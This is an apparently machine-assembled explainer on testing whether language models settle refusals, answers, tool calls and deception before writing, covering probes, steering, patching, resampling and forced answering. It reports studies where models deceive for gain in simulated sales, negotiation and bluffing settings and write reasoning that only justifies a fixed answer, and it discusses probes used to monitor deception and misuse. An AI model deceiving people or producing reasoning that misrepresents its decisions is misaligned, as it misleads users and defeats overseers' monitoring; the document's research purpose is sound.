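# Testing whether a language model's behaviour is decided before it writes anything

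## What it means for a response to be decided before it is written

A language model is a neural network that generates text in small pieces, and it processes the whole prompt before generating the first one. Researchers ask how much of the model's behaviour this initial processing determines, including whether the model will refuse a request, which answer it will give, and whether it will call an outside tool such as a web search. To find out, they run the same prompt many times and count the outcomes, train small classifiers to predict the outcome from the model's internal numbers, and alter those numbers to see whether the outcome changes.

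Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small open models yes/no questions about whether sentences such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" are plausible. The prompt told the models to think step by step, so they wrote out some reasoning before choosing yes or no. The reasoning may have produced the answer, or the prompt alone may have fixed it before the reasoning began, and the transcript would look the same in both cases. Cox and colleagues could often predict the final answer from a model's internal state at the last token before the reasoning, and they concluded that such models often determine their answer in advance. Whether that is right depends on what "determine" means, because the word covers several claims that need different evidence.

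### From prompt to response

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard design in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its result to. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information from the residual streams of earlier tokens to those of later ones. The rest of the layer works on one position at a time. The vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

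The model processes all the prompt tokens in a single pass through its layers, then uses the final vector at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. That last token is the pre-response position, where the model has processed the whole prompt but written nothing. It is often not a word the user typed, because chat software wraps the user's message in a template that ends with a marker opening the model's turn. In the work by Cox and colleagues, the pre-response position was the colon after "Let's think step by step".

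A sampler then draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities and appends it to the text. The model processes the new token and computes new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the response ends. The model generates its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer, in the same way.

### Three claims about an early decision

Someone who says that a response "was decided before it was written" may be making any of these claims:

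- *Near-certainty*: given the prompt, one outcome is almost sure. Run the prompt 100 times and 99 of the runs end in a refusal.
- *Decodability*: a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict the outcome from the activations at the pre-response position.
- *Causation*: an activation at the pre-response position brings the outcome about, so that changing the activation would change the outcome.

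These are three separate claims. A behaviour can be nearly certain before the model writes anything without being decodable at that point. Even if it is decodable, the decoded information may not cause the behaviour.

If a language model always picks the most likely token, the prompt determines its whole output. But when such a model multiplies two ten-digit numbers in writing, the digits of the product need not exist anywhere in the network until it has written the intermediate lines. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured something similar on synthetic reasoning puzzles with several candidate answers. When Qwen3.5-4B was allowed to write out its reasoning, it was right in 98.7% of 1,040 runs, so anyone who knew the solution could have predicted its answer with great confidence. A probe at the prompt position, however, picked the final answer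 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% for guessing.

A different probe might have done better. Sion (2026) stresses in *Before the Choice* that a failed detection is evidence about the instrument and the cases tested, and does not establish that the information is missing. A powerful enough classifier would almost certainly succeed, because it could solve the puzzle itself from the activations for the whole prompt. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", according to *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), because an object's identity may be decodable from activity in the retina, although the retina does not recognise objects. Whether information can be decoded therefore always depends on how powerful the probe is. Researchers keep their probes simple so that a success reflects work done by the model and not by the probe.

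Decodability also doesn't establish causation, because a probe can rely on a feature that correlates with the behaviour without causing it. Suppose a model refuses only requests for a medical diagnosis, and these are the only German prompts in a test set. The activations at the pre-response position encode the prompt's language, so a probe that detects German will predict refusal perfectly. Erasing the information about German would not stop the refusals, because the medical content causes them.

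Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version of this gap in a working model. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to judge factual statements deceptively, and they examined a probe for truth at the last prompt token. They then used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits an activation into thousands of components, to remove a few components at a time. Removing components that weighed heavily in the probe but had little influence on the model's output flipped 6% of the true-or-false answers, compared with 1% for random components. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped between 13% and 27%, depending on how many were removed. So the probe picked up some information that the model used, but most of the components it weighted most heavily were not those that most affected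 the output.

An activation can have a causal effect on a response without making that response nearly certain. For example, if changing one activation raises the refusal rate from 10% to 30%, that activation has a causal effect on refusal, but the model still complies in most runs.

### What the pre-response position can and cannot hold

The activations at the pre-response position are a fixed function of the prompt. The model computes them before any sampling takes place, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this computation involves no randomness, so exactly the same input to the server gives exactly the same output. Suppose a prompt leads to seven refusals and three compliant answers in ten runs. The pre-response activations were the same in all ten, so they may well encode the probability of refusal, but they cannot encode which runs will end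 in refusal. That difference arises only when the sampler starts drawing tokens.

"The same" here means the same up to rounding. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change the last digits. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this effect at the last prompt token of three models. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size left at least 99.9% of the vectors identical to the last bit in two of the models. With the coarser bfloat16 format, it typically moved the vectors by 0.5% to 1.3% of their length, in no systematic direction. Across all the changes of batch size and number format Khatri tried, only 0.076% of the probes' individual verdicts at the prompt changed.

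Such rounding can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. In bfloat16, with the sampler always taking the most likely token, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the paired runs were producing different tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models such small differences early on can grow into different chains of thought. But a probe can't learn from noise that has no consistent direction, so differences between samples from one prompt are still not stored in the state before the first word.

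The architecture also limits how much the pre-response position can determine. The model computes the first token of its response from that position, but it computes each later token from a later position. When it computes the fiftieth token, for example, it can attend to every token of the prompt and to the 49 tokens it has already written. It can therefore retrieve a fact from the middle of the prompt regardless of what the pre-response position contains.

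*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports a small test on arithmetic problems, in which the model's chain of thought begins by restating an equation from the prompt and working out an intermediate value. The researchers replaced the whole state at the last prompt token, from layer 12 upward, with the state from a different problem. The intermediate value that the model wrote did not change in any of the 40 pairs of problems. An earlier team's probe on problems of this type had recovered the final answer in only 18% of cases before the chain of thought, compared with 95% to 100% within it. For this task, the model seems to do the arithmetic as it writes, with access to the equations in the prompt.

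Both positive and negative results from an experiment at the last token therefore need careful interpretation. A probe may detect a copy of information that the model will later take from elsewhere. An intervention may fail because the outcome depends on other positions, which is a limit of patching one position at a time.

### Tools for predicting the outcome

In Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the basic recipe is simple: collect a model's internal representations and train a classifier to predict some property from them. A linear probe is the plainest version. For an activation vector *h* it computes

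p = σ(*w* · *h* + b)

where *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses *w* and b so that p is high for examples with the label (say, "the model went on to refuse") and low for the others. The researcher then checks the probe on prompts that played no part in the training. Even a perfect score would be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, classes as correlational evidence: the activations contain information about the property, and the model may or may not depend on it.

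A still simpler method skips the training. Cox and colleagues averaged the pre-response activations of all the training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

*w* = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result is a difference-of-means direction, which points from the typical "no" state to the typical "yes" state in activation space. Each new question was then scored by how closely its activation lined up with this direction.

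The usual measure of success is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Cox and colleagues obtained AUCs between 0.81 and 0.96 on the sports questions, depending on the model. The range was 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most.

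Identical prompts give identical states, so a probe can't separate a refusal from a compliant answer to the same prompt, and this limits its AUC. Suppose one prompt has a refusal probability of 0.6 and another has 0.4, both are sampled equally often, and a probe always tells them apart. A random refusal then scores higher than a random compliant answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The two tie when they come from the same prompt, which has probability 0.48, and ties count half. The AUC is therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6, and no probe at that position can do better. With refusal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the maximum is 0.9. A mediocre AUC may thus reflect a poor probe or outcomes that the prompt leaves open.

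### Tools for changing the outcome

To test causation, researchers have to interfere with the model while it runs. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the activations:

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*

Here *w* is often the direction from a probe, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. If steering toward "no" turns yes answers into no answers, and an equally strong push in an unrelated direction does so much less often, then *w* captures something that influences the answer. Cox and colleagues flipped many answers using a direction they had found in activations from before the reasoning, but they added it at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer. Their result therefore shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that the activation at the pre-response position caused the answer in an ordinary run. They say they remain agnostic on this.

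Ablation removes information, whereas steering adds it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two common forms. Zero ablation overwrites an activation with zeros, and mean ablation overwrites it with its average over a dataset. A more selective form deletes only one direction from the activation vector. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with a test of this kind, in which they used a probe to find a decodable direction, deleted it, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

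A direction that a probe can decode can affect behaviour in the opposite way to the one expected. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a small model (160 million parameters) at a stage of training when it picked the wrong one of two names more often than not. One suspected cause was a decodable direction that encoded whether a name had appeared before. If it drove the errors, subtracting it should have reduced them. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290 after one full subtraction and to 0.230 after four times that amount.

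Activation patching is more selective than ablation, because it replaces an activation with a real one from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs. The model processes a donor prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. It processes a recipient prompt, similar except in the respect under study. Then it processes the recipient prompt again, with one activation overwritten by its counterpart from the donor. The recovered effect is the share of the gap between donor and recipient that the patch closes:

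recovered effect = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Say the model refuses the donor prompt with probability 0.9 and the recipient prompt with probability 0.1. After the patch, it refuses the recipient prompt with probability 0.7. The patch has closed 0.6 of a gap of 0.8:

(0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

The patch recovers 75% of the gap. Recovering 0% would mean the patch had no effect, and 100% would mean the recipient run behaved like the donor run.

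If the model holds the same information in two places, a patch at either place might recover 75%, so the figure does not show that three quarters of the decision sits in that activation. The figure also depends on the scale. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probabilities can exaggerate or hide an effect, because the same change inside the network may shift a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer differences between logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A comparable scale for the refusal example is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), on which the patch recovers 69% of the effect. If the donor probability had been 0.99 and the patched one 0.9, the patch would have recovered 90% on the probability scale but only 65% on log-odds.

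The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary. In either direction, a patch traces only what differs between the two prompts.

Patching is an application of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses an example from medicine. A drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Part of the drug's total effect is direct, and part comes through the aspirin. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug and an activation corresponds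 to the aspirin.

Vig and colleagues changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", and the ratio of the model's probability for "he" to its probability for "she" rose from about 0.14 to about 13.1. That change is the total effect of the edit. To measure the indirect effect through one component, they kept the original sentence and set only that component to the value it would have had under the edited one. In the refusal example, the total effect of switching from the recipient prompt to the donor prompt is 0.8, and the indirect effect through the patched activation is 0.6. Measuring the direct effect requires a separate run, with the donor prompt and the activation held at its recipient value. The result need not be 0.2, because direct and indirect effects in a nonlinear system need not add up to the total.

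### Why it matters

Text is much easier to audit than activations. If a model's written reasoning produces its answers, a human or another program can read that reasoning and catch a bad decision before the model answers. If the prompt has already fixed the answer, the text may be a justification written to fit it. For example, when Cox and colleagues steered one model toward the wrong answer, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and reasoned correctly from there. An early decision doesn't always make the explanation misleading, because a model may have the right answer at once and then give good reasons for it. Some answers also depend on the written reasoning. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B was right 65% of the time without it and 90% with it.

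The other reason is early warning. Khatri lists probes that developers and researchers already use to detect deception, flag high-stakes conversations and monitor for misuse. These probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. A probe at the pre-response position could give a warning before the model has written a word or used a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report in *Therefore I am. I Think* that a linear probe predicts with very high confidence whether a reasoning model will call a tool, in some cases before the first reasoning token.

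Such an alarm requires only decodability, and it works as long as the prompts resemble those in the probe's training data. A developer who wants to prevent the behaviour by editing the activation also needs causation. Neither method can distinguish between runs on the same prompt, because the state before the response is identical in all of them. If an agent takes a harmful action in three of 100 such runs, a probe at the pre-response position gives all 100 the same score, so the developer must stop all of them or none.

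## Repeated sampling and forced early answers

Researchers can learn a good deal about early decisions without looking at activations, either by running a prompt many times and counting the outcomes or by interrupting a response partway and making the model answer immediately. The counts also put a limit on how well any probe at the pre-response position could predict the outcome, so they are worth collecting before training one.

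### Running one prompt many times

The simplest measurement is to sample perhaps 20 complete responses from the prompt alone, label each one, and use the share with a given outcome to estimate p, that outcome's rate for the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, did this with a single trick question. The user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the model must recommend walking or driving. The right answer is driving, because the car has to be at the car wash.

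Jo put the question to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, under five system-prompt conditions (a system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes the user's message), with the model's thinking mode on and off. Jo ran each of the ten combinations 20 times with sampling and once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The model recommended walking in 194 of the 210 runs (92%), recommended driving in 10, and committed to neither in six. Walking made up 95% of the recommendations. In every combination, at least 85% of the sampled runs gave the wrong answer.

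In four of the combinations, all 20 sampled runs were wrong, but the true rate may be below 100%. A true rate of 86% would still produce 20 wrong answers out of 20 about one time in 20. Labelling can also mislead. In Jo's first set of runs, which stopped after 1,024 tokens, thinking mode seemed to help, with wrong-answer rates of 45% to 95%. But 31 of the 35 thinking-mode runs that contained no recommendation had reached the token limit while the model was still thinking. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the apparent benefit disappeared.

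The paper's title asserts that the commitment came before the reasoning, but these counts show only that the answer was nearly certain, for one question and one model. A model may reliably reason its way to the same answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of evaluating a logical expression. A strong enough model reaches the right result when researchers resample from any step of its reasoning, so the outcome rate is close to 100% before the first word and after every sentence, whether the model found the result in one pass over the prompt or worked it out in writing. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) makes the same point about refusals. A model could decide to refuse during its chain of thought and still refuse every time.

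Repeating greedy runs does not help, because greedy decoding has no randomness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that a greedy run restarted from any point in its own output must reproduce the rest of that output, including the final answer.

Jo looked for direct evidence of an early commitment with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle read "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in walking, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated prompts. It also read "walk" in five of six runs that ended in driving. Jo calls these results preliminary. If they hold up, the model leaned towards walking in nearly all runs, and something later overrode that in a few of them.

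### A ceiling on every pre-response probe

The identical pre-response activations that limit a probe's AUC also limit its accuracy, because the probe has to make the same prediction in every run of a prompt. Suppose the prompt leads to a refusal with probability p. A probe that predicts refusal is right in a share p of the runs, and a probe that predicts compliance is right in a share 1 − p. The better prediction is right in a share max(p, 1 − p), and no amount of information about the prompt can improve on that. Averaging over the prompts in the test set gives the highest accuracy that any such probe can reach:

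ceiling = average over prompts of max(p, 1 − p)

If half the prompts have p = 0.95 and the other half have p = 0.6, the ceiling is (0.95 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.775, or 77.5%. A probe that scores 77% on this test set is close to the ceiling, though 77% would look poor beside a score of 95% on a set where every prompt has a settled outcome.

But a rule that predicts refusal for every prompt also scores 77.5% here, because refusal is the more likely outcome in both halves. If the second half had p = 0.4, the ceiling would still be 77.5%, but the constant rule would score only 67.5%. Reports of a probe's accuracy should therefore include both the ceiling and the constant rule's accuracy. The AUC doesn't have this problem, since a constant rule always gets 0.5. In the original example, a probe that ranks the prompts perfectly by their probability of refusal gets an AUC of about 0.75.

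The ceiling applies to any classifier whose only input is the prompt, including one that uses just the prompt's words. It does not apply to a probe at a later position, where the sampled tokens already differ between runs. Greedy decoding makes every p either 0 or 1, which raises the ceiling to 100%. A probe can therefore score much higher on greedy outputs than on sampled ones, even with the same activations as input.

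Estimating the ceiling takes a fair number of runs, because small samples make prompts look more settled than they are. Suppose p is 0.5, so the true ceiling is 50%. In any five runs, one outcome must have the majority, and its share averages 69%. The more common outcome's share averages 62% with 10 runs and 56% with 50.

### Resampling along the chain of thought

To find out when an outcome becomes settled, researchers measure how often it occurs when the model continues from successive points in a response. They split one finished chain of thought into sentences, then sample a batch of responses from the prompt alone, another from the prompt plus the first sentence, another from the prompt plus the first two, and so on. Each time, the model writes everything after the fixed part afresh. If the refusal rate is 50% from the prompt alone and 100% from the third sentence onwards, the model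 commits at the third sentence, because regenerating the rest no longer changes the outcome. If the rate is already near 0% or 100% from the prompt alone, there is no change to locate.

Yamaguchi and colleagues began with a coarser comparison between the prompt and the whole chain of thought. They collected 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, generated five chains of thought for each, and sampled five final responses from each chain. A grading model scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). They then calculated the standard deviation of the scores across all the responses to a request and across the responses that shared one chain.

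| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation given the prompt | Standard deviation given the prompt and one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

If the prompt alone decided whether the model refused, the choice of chain would make no difference. Fixing the chain reduced the variation in all four models, and removed almost all of it in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. However, part of this drop would appear even if the chain had no effect. If one of 25 responses complies and the rest refuse, the standard deviation is 0.196 overall but averages only 0.08 within chains. Individual requests give stronger evidence, because chance can't plausibly explain some of the results. For a request to explain identity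 theft, three of the Llama-based model's five chains led to refusal in all 10 fresh responses, and the other two led to full compliance in all 10.

The averages also don't show how many requests had no variation. GPT-OSS-20B refused most requests every time, which is why its standard deviation is so low before any chain is fixed. For those requests, the experiment cannot show whether the model computed the refusal from the prompt alone or reached it by reasoning in every run.

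Yamaguchi and colleagues then resampled sentence by sentence, with 10 completions per prefix, on 32 requests per model where different chains led to different outcomes. In the Llama-based model, the variation in outcomes fell sharply in the first few sentences, often after the first. The model refused in all 15 runs when the chain opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", but its mean compliance score was 0.98 when the chain opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation shrank gradually over the whole chain.

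These requests were selected because their scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 across runs of the same prompt. If all scores are 0 or 1, that means a refusal rate between about 24% and 76%, so a pre-response probe could correctly predict at most about 76% of the runs on any one request. The sentence-level results therefore show where the decision falls when the prompt leaves it open, but not how often prompts leave it open.

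Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, applied the same method to deception on a far larger scale. They built five simulated settings in which a model could gain by deceiving someone, though it was not told to: a card game with bluffing, a maze guide paid per instruction, an investment adviser on commission, a used-car sale, and a salary negotiation. The rules of each setting determine whether the model's behaviour is labelled deceptive. In the card game, a move is deceptive if any face-down card differs from the rank the player announces. The maze label is cruder because it counts every move off the shortest path as deceptive, including honest mistakes.

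For each prefix they sampled 50 continuations and calculated the share that ended in deception. If that share rose by more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next, they called the boundary between the two sentences a commitment juncture. The threshold is about three times the standard error of the difference between two such estimates. The share of traces ending in deception that contained a juncture ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On average, the first juncture came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. In the deceptive traces without a juncture, the deception rate presumably started high or climbed in smaller steps.

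Merrill and Srivastava kept only starting situations from which the same model had produced both an honest and a deceptive run, which excluded situations where the prompt made deception nearly certain. The result is therefore weaker evidence against early decisions than it first appears.

They also measured how many continuations the method needs, using 100 per prefix as the reference. With 10 continuations, the estimated rate was off by 0.103 on average, and the method located 74% of the large jumps to within one sentence. With 50, the error fell to 0.033 and the method located 94% of the jumps. By that standard, the 10 completions per prefix in the refusal study are enough for an average over 32 requests but too few to reliably locate the decisive sentence in a single chain. Greater precision takes a lot of computation. The deception corpus required 94.1 million continuations and about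 six weeks on some two dozen graphics processors.

### Forcing an answer at each point

Forced answering is much cheaper. The researcher cuts the chain of thought after a given sentence, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and adds the beginning of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model's probabilities for the next token then give a score for each possible answer. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the preferred answer develops, starting with the answer the model gives after no reasoning at all. (Cox and colleagues also removed or replaced the whole chain of thought, which is a blunter version of the same test.)

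Forced answering can reveal computation that resampling misses. When a model reliably multiplies two long numbers in writing, its resampling curve is flat because it reaches the same answer from every point in the text, but its forced answer will be wrong until it has done enough of the multiplication.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer after every sentence of its reasoning on multiple-choice questions, numerical problems, search queries and choices between tools. The answer often flipped briefly and then reverted, so they also applied a filter that accepts a new answer only once it has held for several sentences. Averaged over the datasets, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and in the tool-choice task it almost never changed. The model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

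Such averages depend heavily on the questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, forced answers matched the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on.

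For yes/no questions, Zhang and colleagues define the moment of commitment exactly. At each token of the response they calculate

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where each probability covers the complete answer phrases, given the text so far. The model has committed at the first token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, provided that the preference does not reverse before the answer becomes readable. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct judge whether the sum of four numbers is even and fill in a five-line form with the verdict on the last line. Across this task and three variations, commitment came on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer was readable, though a stricter replication found shorter leads.

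In the basic version, the answer became readable at about token 43 and the lead was 17 tokens, which puts commitment near token 26, well after the first word. When the model had to say which of two sums was larger, it committed within roughly the first six tokens. It got 16% of those questions wrong, and its preference settled on wrong answers ahead of time too, so δ tracks what the model will say, whether or not it is true.

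Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, applied forced answering to actions. GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a small grid, collect a key and pass a locked door, reasoning before each move. They cut the reasoning short at many points in 1,276 decisions and measured the probabilities of the four possible moves. The move that the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, compared with 0.25 for guessing, and 0.92 in the final quarter. The most probable move changed 6.0 times on average before it stabilised, and the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The probability rose in nearly the same way when they used only text from before the first mention of a chosen move, so the model was not just repeating a decision it had already written down.

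Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, describe a more abrupt process. They forced three models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning on four sets of maths, logic and science problems. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that produces the largest rise in the model's confidence in its forced answer. Depending on the problem set, this sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning of a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% of the way through that of GPT-OSS-20B. On maths problems, the largest rise in GPT-OSS-20B was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

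GPT-OSS-20B thus appears to settle on an answer gradually in the grid and abruptly in mathematics. Averaging accounts for some of the difference, because sudden jumps at different places combine into a smooth curve. But the model's preferred move changes six times per decision, which suggests that it really does waver more in the grid.

Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace in which the model was already right without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The answers to those questions are the most likely to be settled at the pre-response position. On the remaining questions, many chains passed through confident intermediate guesses that the model later dropped. Two independent chains on the same maths problem typically shared most of these guesses (median overlap 0.71), at almost the same relative positions. A model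 that makes the same intermediate guesses on every run can be highly predictable and still need the reasoning to reach its answer.

They also tested whether the text after the boundary matters. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, they altered 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the boundary, and in 61% when they came before it. With half the numbers altered, it kept its answer in 72% and 27% of runs. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because they left the early part intact when they altered the later part, but removed the later part when they altered the early one. Altering half the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of the answers, so that text had some effect.

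### Whether the forced answer is the real one

If a model is forced to answer early, its answer may differ from the one it would have reached. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words added to force an answer push the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared forced and free answers to questions about future events. When the model had to answer before any reasoning, its answer matched its most common free answer on 67% of the test questions and 56% of a later set from early 2026.

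A forced answer can also look settled before it is final. *VERS* (2026) let a model reason until four forced answers in a row agreed, which took about 540 tokens. Returning that answer gave an accuracy of 39.5%, 13.7 percentage points lower than letting the model finish as usual. Ending the reasoning at the same point but letting the model write its answer freely lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points, so most of the loss came from forcing the answer, not from the missing reasoning. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that some models continue reasoning in the answer section when their reasoning is cut very early. Forcing an answer may reduce accuracy because it prevents this.

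Combining the two methods gives a better check. The researcher finds the point where the forced answer appears and then samples new continuations from it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports this check for 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had reached a correct answer to a maths problem. In 348 cases, all four continuations kept the answer. In the 12 cases whose original chains had ended in a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct one, compared with 98.0% in the other cases. Wrong answers are less stable than correct ones. In *VERS*, stopping the reasoning early reduced accuracy most on questions where the settled answer was wrong, because the model would have corrected some of those answers.

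Okcu and colleagues tested how strongly the reasoning text determines a forced answer. They added one sentence to the reasoning in the grid task, asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move. The forced move switched to that choice in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it had at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases. They also paired the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, and found that the borrowed reasoning influenced the forced move more than the prompt did in this task. The move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that belonged to the actual prompt. This held even when they borrowed only the first tenth of the reasoning, possibly because such passages restate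 the agent's position.

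## Predicting behaviour from the model's state before the first word

A probe at the pre-response position lets the model respond as usual, which avoids the main weakness of forced answers. Such probes have predicted how long a response will be, which option a model will choose after writing an explanation, and whether it will refuse. They do no better than guessing on other targets.

### From the next few tokens to small sums

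Early studies looked only slightly ahead. Future Lens, a method that Pal and colleagues published in 2023, tests whether the activation at one position already contains information about the token after next. As *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes it, the researcher fits a linear map

F(*h*) = W*h* + b

from the activation at position t to the model's final-layer activation at position t + 1. The model's own output layer then turns the result into token probabilities. The model normally uses the activation at t + 1 to predict the token that follows, so if the map works, that prediction was already available one step earlier. It works for the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. In the late layers, the state from which the model picks the article also predicts the word after it.

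In general text, probes can predict only a few tokens ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on three models to predict the token k places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at eight tokens it was about the same as that of a baseline using only token frequencies. Even a successful prediction doesn't necessarily show that the model has a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later tokens, although writing them takes no planning.

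*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) used problems whose answers the model has to compute, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After three worked examples, the model copied out the equations, solved them one at a time and gave the answer. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. All the values were single digits, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

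In Qwen2.5-7B, probes recovered the value of B, which takes one addition, with 99.7% accuracy before the reasoning began. For A, which requires B first, the best accuracy was 54.7% before the reasoning and 100% during it. In a longer problem, where A depended on B and B depended on C, the accuracies before the reasoning were 25.1% for A, 49.0% for B and 99.8% for C. Results from nine models on the two-variable problem were similar, with accuracies of 86.5% to 100% for B and 39.6% to 72.5% for A. The middling accuracies for A could arise without a half-finished calculation. If the first equation is A = 8 + B and all values are single digits, A must be 8 or 9, so a probe that detects only the 8 will do better than guessing.

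The models also computed values that the answer didn't depend on. When Kudo and colleagues added an equation for such a variable, C, they could still decode its value with 99.1% accuracy before the reasoning began.

These accuracies are the highest across all positions in the prompt, and the best position was not the last one. B was readable at the end of the equation that defined it, but much less so at the three final tokens, "A=?". When Kudo and colleagues replaced the states at the end of that equation with states from a problem with a different B, the final answer changed to match the new value in all 2,000 test problems. Replacing the states at the three final tokens changed none of the answers. The model had computed B before its first word but had not stored it at the pre-response position.

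### Length and content of the response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tried to predict properties of whole responses, including the number of tokens in a reply, the number of steps in a maths solution, which of four animals would appear in a story, and which of five options the model would choose after an explanation. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer, and the models used greedy decoding.

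For both versions, the probes beat random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for the animals and 20% for the options. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the actual ones in the tuned models, and more weakly in the base models. A probe trained on one dataset, such as school maths problems, still worked on another, such as competition problems, but was less accurate. The probes also predicted reply length better than the models did when the researchers asked them to estimate it. The base models' estimates were almost unrelated to the actual lengths, and most of the tuned models did only slightly better.

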